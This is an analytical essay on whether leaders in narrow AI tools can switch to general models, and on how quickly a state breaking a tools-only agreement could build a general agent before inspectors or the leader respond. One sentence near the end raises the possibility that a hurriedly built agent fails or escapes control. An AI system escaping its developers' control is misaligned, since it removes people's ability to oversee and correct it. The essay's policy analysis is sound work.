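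Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others (95 percent interval roughly 0.8 to 2.9), a 20 percent increase on their earlier output. They also released 2.9 more products for government. The two groups had been developing at similar rates beforehand, and adjusting for age, capital and earlier output barely changed the result. But a count of products shows little about their quality or profits, and the program that sorted the products by type of customer was right only about 72 percent of the time.

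This research is good evidence that data collected for one use can help with a similar one. Video from police cameras helped companies make products for shops because both jobs involve recognising faces. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* presented the research as a sign that states like China may have a decisive advantage over democracies in face recognition, but the study doesn't test that because it compares Chinese companies only with each other.

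In Beraja and colleagues' model, a government contract gives a company data and experience in handling data, both of which it can reuse elsewhere, but also takes up its engineers' time. Street video is of little use for training a language model. A company that moved from facial recognition to language models would therefore keep the experience but lose most of the value of the data, and it would start late if its engineers were busy with police contracts.

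### Kai-Fu Lee's forecast

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's business in China, made the best-known forecast that data would favour China. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, he argued that the main discoveries had already been made and that the next stage was applying them. He thought that once a country had enough computing power and competent engineers, the amount of data would matter most, and China had more of it than anyone. He rated China ahead of the United States by 60 to 40 in "perception AI", which includes face and speech recognition, and expected that lead to grow to 80 to 20 within five years.

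Lee's forecast for perception looks reasonable. Megvii still ranked near the top in a later NIST test, according to ID Tech Wire's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST’s Latest FRTE Report*. But before the five years were up, the main contest had moved to general models, which learn mostly from text that anyone can collect. Lee had treated computing power as something a country needs only enough of, but it became a bottleneck. Table.Media's *Why China’s AI dreams are crumbling* (2023) reported that Chinese companies didn't have enough suitable chips to build models like ChatGPT.

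Lee had written that another breakthrough as big as deep learning could upset his forecast. In 2023 he founded a language-model company, 01.AI. He may still prove right about products. Shen (2026), in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, quotes Chinese executives and investors who think China is better than the United States at getting AI applications to ordinary users, although its best models are slightly behind. One of the executives works for Alibaba, which sells such applications.

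### Who built China's general models

Caixin Global (2025) names six start-ups, known as the Six Little Tigers, as leaders in Chinese general models, with ByteDance and Alibaba as their big established rivals. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, soon joined them. None of these was a face-recognition company, but two of the six drew heavily on people from one.

| Start-up | Origins | Main business in 2026 |
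| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu | Tsinghua University | General models |
| MiniMax | Founder spent six years at SenseTime | General models and consumer apps |
| StepFun | Founder came from Microsoft, most core algorithm staff from Megvii | Models for phones, and its own phone |
| Moonshot | Founder was a language-model researcher | Selling access to its models |
| Baichuan | Founder had run a search engine | Medicine |
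| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee | Applications for businesses |

Zhipu had a head start in language. *Chinese AI Startups Make Gains in Challenge to U.S.-based OpenAI* (Liu and Han, 2025) dates its first large language model to August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. StepFun drew leadership as well as engineers from the face recognition industry. Yin Qi, who co-founded the face recognition company Megvii, helped plan StepFun's strategy from the beginning and became its chairman in January 2026, according to 镜相工作室's *阶跃星辰* (2026).

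The older companies did worse. *Why China's Four Dragons of AI Vision in Vertical Fields Have Fallen* (Du and Yu, 2025) describes how SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk responded to ChatGPT. Only SenseTime committed fully to large models, and a person familiar with its investments told Du and Yu that it had reacted too slowly. Megvii concentrated on logistics robots and cars, while Yitu stayed in security. CloudWalk released a large model in May 2023 but made little money from it. All four struggled to keep staff, who could join or start a new company.

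钛媒体's *商汤第一次赚钱，靠的是一场“拆家”* compares SenseTime with MiniMax, which former SenseTime vice president Yan Junjie founded. In late August 2026, SenseTime was worth about HK$60 billion and MiniMax nearly HK$110 billion, although SenseTime's revenue was more than three times as large. Media reports counted 32 companies spun off from SenseTime or founded by its former employees. These companies raised more than 47 billion yuan in the first half of 2026.

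SenseTime has had some success since changing direction. SenseTime (2026) reports that generative AI brought in nearly 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year, when it made its first profit since listing on the stock market. But it would have made a loss without gains on investments, sales of subsidiaries and similar items. Caixin's *商汤上半年营收扭亏 三年以上应收账款占比近五成* (2026) also found that 46 percent of what customers owed SenseTime was more than three years old.

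Some of SenseTime's older assets proved useful. The company had built large computing centres for its vision business, and its generative AI division now also rents out computing power. Its experience with images may also have helped, since image generation is close to its old speciality. In November SenseTime said that its latest image generator ranked behind only OpenAI's on one leaderboard, though the company chose which results to report.

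General models added to troubles these companies already had. Du and Yu write that the market for vision software was saturated by 2019, and that local governments cut spending on such projects after the pandemic. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, SenseTime's share price fell by nearly half on the day early investors became free to sell. The United States had put SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu on a trade blacklist in October 2019. In *China’s AI unicorns aim to reduce reliance on government surveillance business*, Feng and Xue (2020) thought the blacklist had hurt the companies' supplies less than people had feared. It may have mattered more once they needed thousands of advanced chips. Yitu gave up on one stock market listing, and regulators held up Megvii's with questions about its profits, according to The China Project's *Can China’s AI industry live up to the hype?*. So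 both companies were short of capital just as training large models became expensive.

### Google's two recoveries

DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 with AlphaGo, and later led protein structure prediction with AlphaFold. But Google was unprepared for ChatGPT. Bard, Google's first response to ChatGPT, disappointed people in 2023. The following year, Google's AI search summaries included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

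By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best model in the world, and OpenAI's chief executive declared an internal emergency. Google then lost its lead. *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026) reports that its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed its release dates in June and July 2026. In August, *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸* (博阳, 2026) reported that SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's chance of regaining the lead at practically zero. At the end of November, *Gemini为什么突然又行了* (DeepTech深科技, 2026) explained why Gemini had suddenly become good again.

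The first recovery owed a lot to chips and staff. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. According to Big Technology, the merged group pooled the company's researchers and computing power and trained on Google's own chips, which spared it the shortages its competitors faced. Fortune (2026) also points to the return of Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who pressed staff to work longer hours and release products faster. Demis Hassabis, who led the combined laboratory, said it needed 12 to 18 months to learn how to supply models to the rest of the company.

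Google's audience probably helped its products more than its models. The number of people who regularly used Gemini more than doubled in a year, to 900 million in May 2026, partly because Google could offer it to people who already used its search engine and phones. Users bring in money and usage data, but they didn't keep Gemini ahead of its rivals. In August 2026, Google was struggling to match them.

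Owning chips wasn't enough either. Google planned to spend as much as $205 billion in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). But insiders quoted in 财联社's *谷歌AI急了！从创始人下场督战到DeepMind大洗牌，Gemini能否实现突围？* (2026) blamed Gemini's slow progress on a lack of compute and on disagreements among its leaders, which left work on coding short of resources. SemiAnalysis said the Gemini team had long competed for chips with Google's cloud business, which rents them to outside customers, and thought the cloud business had won. A leader in narrow tools could face the same conflict if it needs its chips to serve existing users.

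In August 2026 Google gave Koray Kavukcuoglu the final say over DeepMind's major decisions. He credits Gemini's second recovery to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI. This is a manager's account of his own success, though it may be true. Google had been working on Gemini 4 before he took charge, so some of the improvement was probably already under way.

DeepMind's narrow successes seem to have contributed much less. Records of Go games and protein structures are of little use for training a chatbot. The skill in reinforcement learning that DeepMind gained from AlphaGo is more likely to have helped, because reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning. Yet OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and Google followed about three months later. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left to start a company in November 2025,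 and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, had left by August 2026. Gemini's second recovery happened without either of them, though their former colleagues may have kept using what they had learned.

A bigger problem with using Google as evidence is that in 2022 it was a pioneer of general models as well as a leader in several narrow fields, so its recovery can't show that a purely narrow lead converts into a general one. Its researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, in 2017, and Google had trained large language models before ChatGPT appeared. Even SemiAnalysis credits Google with most of the founding breakthroughs.

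Baidu, the Chinese search company, had many of the same advantages as Google and did worse. It opened a deep-learning institute in 2013 and hired the researcher Andrew Ng a year later. In March 2023 it became one of the first big Chinese companies to release a rival to ChatGPT, called Ernie Bot. Within two years Ernie Bot had fewer active users than DeepSeek or ByteDance's Doubao, TMTPost (钛媒体) reports. Baidu had far fewer chips than Google, which may explain part of the difference, but the two companies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

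### Why leaders stay with the old technology

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark offered one explanation in *Architectural Innovation*, a 1990 paper about established companies that fail when a technological change looks small. They distinguish knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how the components fit together. A company that makes large ceiling fans knows about blades and motors, so a portable fan looks easy to make. But the parts interact differently in a portable fan, and the company has organised its departments and the communication between them around the old design. Its engineers may not notice which of their habits no longer apply.

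Henderson and Clark tested this idea on makers of the machines that print circuits onto chips. In nearly every new generation of these machines, the established leader invested heavily and still lost to a newcomer.

SenseTime fits this account well. By 2022 it could produce tens of thousands of separate commercial models, and hardware and subcontracted work made up 88 percent of its cost of sales. It was organised to make many small models and install them for one customer after another. A language-model company also relies on neural networks, chips and engineers, but devotes most of its resources to one large model that serves everybody. Yan Junjie could organise MiniMax this way from the start, without restructuring an old business. Google had to reorganise, which included merging its two laboratories.

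If this explanation is right, a country could lose much less than its leading companies do. Engineers who left SenseTime for MiniMax, for example, took their skills to another Chinese company.

*Leapfrogging in International Competition*, a 1993 paper by Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon, explains how a leading country can fall behind. In its model, the leading country has long experience with an old technology and therefore pays high wages. A new technology then appears that is less productive at first but has more room to improve. Companies in the leading country have no immediate reason to switch, while those in a poorer country do.

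Suppose a worker in the leading country earns $200 a day and makes 10 units with the old technology, so each unit costs $20 in wages. With the new technology the same worker would make only 6 units at first, at $33 each. In the following country a worker earns $100 a day. Using the old technology without experience, that worker makes 4 units at $25 each, which is too expensive to compete. Using the new technology, the worker makes 6 units at about $17 each and undercuts the leader. In general, the follower can compete with the new technology if

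*a*_new / *a*_old > *w*_follower / *w*_leader

where *a*_new is output per worker with the new technology at first, *a*_old is the leader's output with the old one, and *w* is the wage. Here 0.6 is greater than 0.5. If practice later raises output to 20 units, the follower's cost falls to $5, while the leader would still have to start at $33. The leader's companies could all gain by practising together from the beginning, but none of them wants to bear the early losses, because the experience would spread to its competitors.

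This model describes the face-recognition companies better than it describes countries. In 2020 a language model couldn't help police find a face, so a company with police contracts had good reason to keep improving its vision software. But among countries, the United States moved first. It paid higher wages than China and already led AI research as a whole, so it didn't leapfrog anyone.

### HMS Dreadnought

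Britain's battleship HMS *Dreadnought*, finished in December 1906, shows a leader making the switch on purpose. It carried ten heavy guns, where earlier battleships usually carried four, and its steam turbines made it faster. It made every older battleship second-rate, and Britain had far more of those than Germany. Critics in Britain complained that the navy had thrown away its advantage and invited Germany to compete from an equal start.

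Germany started building similar ships but didn't catch up. By August 1914 Britain had about 29 battleships and battlecruisers of the new kind and Germany about 17. Britain still had the largest shipbuilding industry in the world, along with gun factories, turbine makers and experienced workers. The navy built *Dreadnought* in little more than a year, partly by using gun mountings ordered for two battleships of the older kind. Germany had to widen the Kiel Canal before its new ships could use it, and finished the work only in the summer of 1914.

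The table checks the conditions of Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon's model against both cases. The entries are judgements.

| Condition for the leader to fall behind | Chinese face-recognition companies | Britain in 1906 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The new technology is worse at first | Yes, for their existing customers | No, the first ship was already better |
| Experience with the old technology helps little | In part: data didn't carry over, but engineers did | No, shipyards and workers carried over |
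| The follower has lower costs | In part: start-ups had no old business to protect | No clear German advantage |
| The new technology can improve much more | Yes | Yes |

Henderson and Clark's theory might have predicted trouble for Britain, because *Dreadnought* was largely a new arrangement of guns, armour and engines that navies already knew. But the navy planned the change itself, and its head, Admiral Fisher, had the authority to push it through. Other countries were already working on similar designs, so waiting wouldn't have protected the old fleet for long.

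In this comparison, the old battleships resemble finished AI tools, and the shipyards resemble chips, engineers and research software. The battleships suddenly lost much of their value, but the shipyards remained as useful as before. A state that bought its AI tools from abroad, or made them with few chips, has the tools but little capacity to build their successors.

### Where states differ from companies

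Unlike SenseTime, a government can move engineers between companies, take over computing centres and pay for years of losses, so a determined state would probably lose less than the failures of individual companies suggest. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon's trap depends on each company looking after its own costs, but a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival can order the switch, as Britain's did.

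Governments can also hold their companies back. Feng and Xue cite an estimate that surveillance made up more than half of all AI applications in China in 2019. As long as the police were paying for better face recognition, the companies had reason to keep their best engineers on it. A state that depends on its narrow AI tools for defence could be just as reluctant to move engineers off them.

The companies had some advantages that a compliant leader would lack. No agreement stopped Google from training language models before 2022, so it had experienced staff when it needed them. The most important methods were public. Google also knew about ChatGPT as soon as everyone else did, and its engineers could try it. A defector would hide its agent for as long as possible.

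A leader that has to guess what its rival is doing may respond too late or too much. In 1909 British ministers feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding, and Britain ordered eight new capital ships that year instead of four. Germany was building far more slowly than the ministers had feared.

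## Could a lagging state finish a general agent before the leader responds?

A defector can build more slowly than the leader and still finish first, because it starts earlier. The leader has to discover the project, move its engineers and chips back to general agents, and then build one. Whether that gives the defector enough time depends largely on how fast it can work alone. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from developers who have had another developer to follow.

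### How far behind followers are now

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of models whose weights anyone can download. For each one, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights came out. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

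On this measure, an open-weight model falls a day further behind every day until a better one replaces it. If a developer releases a model every four months, and each is two months behind at release, the developer is four months behind on average and six months behind just before the next release.

That may be why press reports from the same year differ so much. In July, Chow wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models. Alibaba owns the newspaper Chow writes for. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's main index that month, but by mid-September it ranked ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In late November, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*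 (2026) that the gap could be as long as nine months, citing export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

Averages over longer periods are about four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports this average for releases between January and May 2026, compared with about three months in October 2025. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) calculates 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

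Followers seem to be somewhat further behind in cybersecurity, one of the fields where a lagging state has most to fear from the leader's tools. Epoch AI combines the results of cybersecurity tests into a single score, though some scores rest on only a few tests. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157 in March) and GPT-5.5 (162 in April). Barry bases the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on this comparison.

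Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on slightly older models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged one of the same models, GLM-5.2, to be "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

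Several of these figures probably make the followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting research articles, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

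None of these comparisons covers unreleased models. A government thinking of defecting would know how good its own are but would have to guess at the leader's.

### Two ways for a follower to advance

A lag of a few months doesn't mean that the follower could cover the same distance alone in a few months. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan separates the follower's own research from diffusion, meaning what it picks up from the leader:

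follower's speed = own research + *δ* × (leader's ability − follower's ability)

Here *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips and as its models become more useful to its researchers. Diffusion is fast when the leader is far ahead and stops when the follower catches up.

For a simple case, put the gap at 100 units, let diffusion close 10 percent of it each month, and let the follower's own research add a steady 2.5 units. The follower starts at 12.5 units a month. If the leader has been moving at the same speed, it is eight months ahead. Now let the leader halt. By the time the follower has closed half the gap, diffusion adds only 5 units a month instead of 10. If *a* is the speed of own research and *G* is the gap when the leader halts, catching up takes

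ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* = ln(5) / 0.1 ≈ 16 months

So a leader that was eight months ahead stays ahead for 16 months after it stops.

Gan's main scenario assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to reach a leader that had stopped advancing. Gan took these two judgements from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development, and chose the speeds of research and diffusion to fit them. With those speeds, the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion. This result is sensitive to the two judgements. In the simplified version with steady research, a follower that needs 12 months to catch up gets 94 percent of its progress from diffusion if it starts four months behind, but 58 percent if it starts eight months behind.

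Gan also assumes that each side's compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute makes research only twice as fast. Both assumptions are guesses, and Gan describes all the inputs as illustrative. Compute has recently grown more slowly than Gan assumes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months.

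The follower in Gan's scenario also does its own research at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. If research pace grows with the square root of compute, that is the pace the leader would have with 1.7 percent of its compute. China has much more than that. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. On the same assumption, a state with a seventh of the leader's compute would do research at about 38 percent of the leader's pace.

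Gan tests followers on either side of that figure, all of them six months behind:

| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Initial progress from diffusion | Months to reach a halted leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13% (main scenario) | 81% | 12.0 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 |
| 71% | None | 6.0 |
| 100% (equal compute) | None | 4.4 |

A follower like China would fall between the second and third rows, getting about half its progress from diffusion and needing about eight months to catch up. Both estimates assume that it uses its chips as well as the leader does, which is doubtful for chips with immature software.

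### When nobody is ahead

Under a tools-only agreement, the leader isn't making new general agents that a defector could learn from. The defector can still study old papers and download old models, but these can only bring it up to the last public frontier, meaning the best agents whose methods or weights became available before the agreement. In the formula, that fixed level replaces the leader's ability, so the diffusion term stays at zero once the defector reaches it.

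How much this slows the defector depends on how much it was learning from others. In Gan's main scenario, losing diffusion would cut the follower's speed to 19 percent of its previous level, so six months of work would take 32 months. For a follower like China, the same work would take 10 to 15 months. These figures leave out growth in chips and the help that better models give researchers, both of which would shorten these times.

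The formula doesn't account for the added difficulty of pioneering, when no one else has shown which methods work. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it was 130 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count, and OpenAI had already shown with o1 that training a model to reason at length worked. A defector that had passed the last public frontier would have no such evidence. Some of its large training runs would test ideas that don't work, and it couldn't learn from competitors' releases which ones to drop.

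How long the defector spends in this position depends on how capable an agent it wants. If an agent slightly better than those of late 2026 is enough, released models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would already provide most of what it needs. If it needs an agent that can replace whole research teams, it would have to do most of the work without anyone to copy.

The leader would also have to pioneer once it responded, but it might have an easier start. If the agreement let it store unreleased models, it could begin beyond the public frontier. Evidence that a rival had spent a year on one approach would suggest that the approach was promising, and the leader could learn from any agent the rival put to use. Gan's model leaves out this diffusion from the follower to the leader, so it may understate how fast a leader could recover from being overtaken.

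### A timing example

Let *B* be the time the defector needs to build its agent, *D* the time until the leader detects the project, *S* the time the leader needs to switch back to agents, and *L* the time it then needs to build one. The defector finishes first if

*B* < *D* + *S* + *L*

Suppose *B* is 24 months, which is about how long DeepSeek and Moonshot took to get from their founding to R1 and Kimi K2, though they had plenty to copy. Suppose also that the leader needs three months to switch and has ten times the defector's compute. With square-root returns, the leader works √10 ≈ 3.2 times as fast, so it builds the same agent in 7.6 months. The defector then finishes first only if detection takes more than 24 − 3 − 7.6 = 13.4 months.

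More generally, if the leader has *R* times the compute and its research is *s* times as productive as the defector's with equal compute, the latest safe detection date is

*B* × (1 − 1/(*s*√*R*)) − *S*

The table gives this date in months, keeping *B* at 24 and *S* at three. The right-hand column could describe a leader that kept coding agents as useful as OpenAI's were in autumn 2026, facing a defector without such agents. In the left-hand column, the defector has them and the leader does not.

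| Leader's compute advantage | Leader's research a fifth less productive | Equally productive | A quarter more productive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Too late from the start | Too late from the start | 1.8 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 | 7.1 | 9.9 |
| 7-fold | 9.7 | 11.9 | 13.7 |
| 10-fold | 11.5 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| 25-fold | 15.0 | 16.2 | 17.2 |

The first few multiples of compute matter most. Going from three times the defector's compute to ten times gives the leader another six months to detect the project, but going from ten to 25 times adds less than three months. A leader that gave up much of its advantage in chips to get the agreement signed would therefore need to detect the project much sooner. With equal compute and equally good research, it would lose even if it found out on the first day.

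Much depends on the assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute. If speed rose in proportion to compute, a leader with ten times as much compute would take 2.4 months to build a general agent and could detect the lagging state's project as late as 18.6 months after it began. If speed rose only with the fourth root, building would take 13.5 months and the leader would have to detect the project within 7.5 months.

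Better research tools on both sides help the defector. If the same agents speed up both states' research equally, the leader keeps its relative advantage, but the contest is shorter, which leaves less time to notice the defection. In the next table, the defector's building time varies and the leader has ten times the compute.

| Defector's building time (months) | Leader's building time | Latest safe detection |
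| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | 11.4 | 21.6 |
| 24 | 7.6 | 13.4 |
| 19.2 (research on both sides 1.25 times as fast) | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 6.7 (research on both sides 3.6 times as fast) | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The last row assumes agents that do 80 percent of the research ten times faster, and agents in late 2026 were far from able to do that. But a leader would probably want to know about a rival's project well before the rival's agents got that good, because from then on the leader would have only weeks to respond.

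The three months allowed for switching may be the most optimistic number in the example. Each extra month leaves the leader one month less to detect the project, so a leader that needs a year to reassemble its teams, free its chips from other work and recover old methods has to detect it within 4.4 months. A leader that needs more than 16 months loses even if its inspectors find the project immediately. Keeping a team in practice, if the agreement allows it, therefore helps the leader as much for each month it saves on switching as detecting the project a month earlier.

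Growth in chips also changes the example. If research capacity on each side doubles every year, as in Gan's scenario, and a project that starts on the day of signing still takes 24 months, the deadline moves from 13.4 months to 16.3, because the leader builds later, when it has more chips. But a defector that complies for two years first could do the same work in under ten months, and the leader would have to detect it within about four.

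In Gan's main scenario, the time the follower needs to reach a halted leader falls from 12 months at the start of the agreement to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Neither state has worked on a general agent in those two years and the gap between them looks unchanged, but the growing stock of chips has made defection much quicker. A limit on new chips would slow the fall in catch-up time.

### Would monitoring find the project in time?

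The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a scenario for a monitored halt. As Gan describes it, China and the United States promise each other in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They halt development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Both sides also make their research transparent.

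A tools-only agreement would stop development earlier than Plan A would. When Plan A's pause began, both states would already have general agents, which could help with a secret advance. A state that broke a tools-only agreement would have further to go. But a leader that had only made tools would probably respond more slowly than one that had been running expert-level agents until the day of the pause.

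Counting chips is useful even if inspectors never find the project, because it limits how big the project can be. If the audits leave the defector with only a fifth of the chips it would otherwise have used, its building time rises from 24 months to about 54, assuming square-root returns. The leader still needs 7.6 months to build and three to switch, so it has 43 months to detect the project instead of 13.

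Gan assumes that monitoring finds proof of a secret project at a steady average rate of *m* times a month, so the chance of finding proof at least once within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). States can pay for a higher rate, but only up to what the agreement is worth to them.

In Gan's example, a detection rate of 0.032 a month is enough to deter the follower at the start, although inspectors would take 31 months on average to detect a violation. Complying is worth 2.5 to the follower, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2, and the open race that follows if it is caught is worth 1.0. With a 32 percent chance of being caught before it catches up, a follower that defects can expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5, so it gains nothing by defecting. But these values are invented, and a government that valued a breakout more, or expected to do well in an open race, would need closer watching.

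Deterring a rival is also easier than reliably catching one. The table applies three rates to the 13.4-month deadline from the timing example.

| Monitoring | Findings a month | Average time to a finding | Chance of a finding within 13.4 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just enough to deter, at the start | 0.032 | 31 months | 35% |
| The most either state would pay for | 0.056 | 18 months | 53% |
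| Enough for 90 percent reliability | 0.172 | 6 months | 90% |

To be 90 percent sure of detecting a defector in time, a leader would need about three times as much monitoring as the states in Gan's example would pay for. So if deterrence failed, a defector would have a real chance of finishing its project before the leader knew about it.

Growth in chips also makes deterrence more expensive. The rate needed rises from 0.032 a month at the start to 0.067 after two years, and it passes the highest rate the states would pay for at 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. With monitoring at its original cost, the limit moves to 25.5 months if both states also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, because compliance becomes safer and so more attractive. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, so it would need cheaper monitoring, better terms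 or slower growth in chips than the example assumes, though Gan doesn't conclude that it would fail.

### Would the leader answer at all?

A leader that detects the project in time may still decide not to build its own agent. In Gan's main example, the leader does respond, because it values an open race at 1.0 and waiting while its rival advances at only 0.6. Those values are based on a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both states race and a 20 percent chance if only one advances.

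A more detailed risk model of the same scenario gives far worse odds. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent for a race from the start of the pause and 2.3 percent for a three-year pause followed by a restart. At those odds the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to respond isn't credible and no amount of monitoring would deter a defector. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of joint safety research has made a race more survivable. With monitoring at the original price, the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

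A lagging state could therefore finish first if the leader were too frightened to compete. The lagging state would have to be much less worried than the leader, since both would face the same catastrophe. Governments disagree about this risk, and the less frightened one would find defection more attractive and its rival's threats less convincing.

The timing condition covers only the case where the leader responds by building its own agent. The leader could also impose sanctions or threaten force, and it could do either before its agent was finished. A defector that expected such measures might give up a project it could otherwise have finished in time.

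### What finishing first would be worth

The lagging state wants parity, and finishing an agent a few months early may not provide it. The leader would still have ten times as many chips, so it could run more copies of its own agent. If the lagging state finishes four months ahead and runs 10,000 copies, they will have done 40,000 months of work by the time the leader finishes. If the leader then runs 100,000 copies of an equally good agent, they will match the lagging state's growing total in about two weeks.

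That calculation treats all work as equal, which would be wrong if the first agents could quickly make better ones. At the research speeds of late 2026, four months with agents produces about five months' worth of research. If agents made research 3.6 times as fast, four months would produce more than 14 months' worth, and the defector might build the next generation of agents before the leader had built its first.

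*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models when an early lead in AGI lasts. It tracks the gaps between two economies in AI quality, adoption and hardware, and in some versions capital. These gaps affect each other because better AI gets more use, use generates experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Thousands of simulations with different assumptions fall into two groups. In some, the spread of technology and slow investment shrink the lead until the two economies converge. In others, the feedback is strong enough for a modest lead to grow into lasting dominance.

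Sytsma finds that profits and experience from use can lead to dominance, as self-improving AI can. A defector with few chips would have better AI for a few months, but it would have less hardware throughout, so it could run fewer agents, earn less from them and learn less from their use. Unless its agents improved themselves very quickly, the feedback from profits and experience would tend to favour the leader once the leader had its own agent. Sytsma's model assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and that developers can deploy it safely, so it leaves out the possibility that an agent built in a hurry fails or escapes control.

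Sytsma also finds that a follower gains much more by intervening while the economic gap is small. A lagging state could take this as a reason to defect early, before tools make the leader too rich to catch. But in Sytsma's earlier simulations, tools alone raised output by only 3 percent by 2045, which is too little to start the self-reinforcing growth that the lagging state fears. The state could start that growth itself by introducing agents.

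Abiri argues that leads in AI fade, as the American lead in models did. If he is right, a state that broke the agreement to build a general agent first would gain only a few months' lead. But his evidence comes from a period of open publication, and an agent kept secret would spread more slowly until the state that built it started using it widely.

One result from Gan's scenario supports the view that a defector's lead would be short. If the follower advances from the first day of a three-year pause and the leader never notices, the follower overtakes after 12 months. The leader restarts on schedule at month 36, and at month 39.6 it is still the first to reach the final milestone, AI better than human scientists in every field. It can catch up because the follower's own research is slow and the follower has had nobody to learn from since it took the lead. If the follower were more like China,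 whose research would be nearly three times as fast, the leader might well not recover in time.

The defector's gain depends on what it could do with a temporary lead. If it could use its agent to disable the leader's computer networks or weapons within months, finishing first might be decisive. Matching the leader in medicine, industry and science would take years of running agents on chips the defector doesn't have, and it would still lack the secret measurements behind some of the leader's military tools.

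A state that mainly wants better civilian tools can take the slower and safer route of catching up in tools directly, without building a general agent. Tools remain legal under the agreement, so companies keep selling them, researchers keep publishing about them and engineers keep changing jobs. This diffusion, which a defector loses once it passes the last public agent, continues to help a compliant state, although it won't reach the tools that the leader keeps secret.
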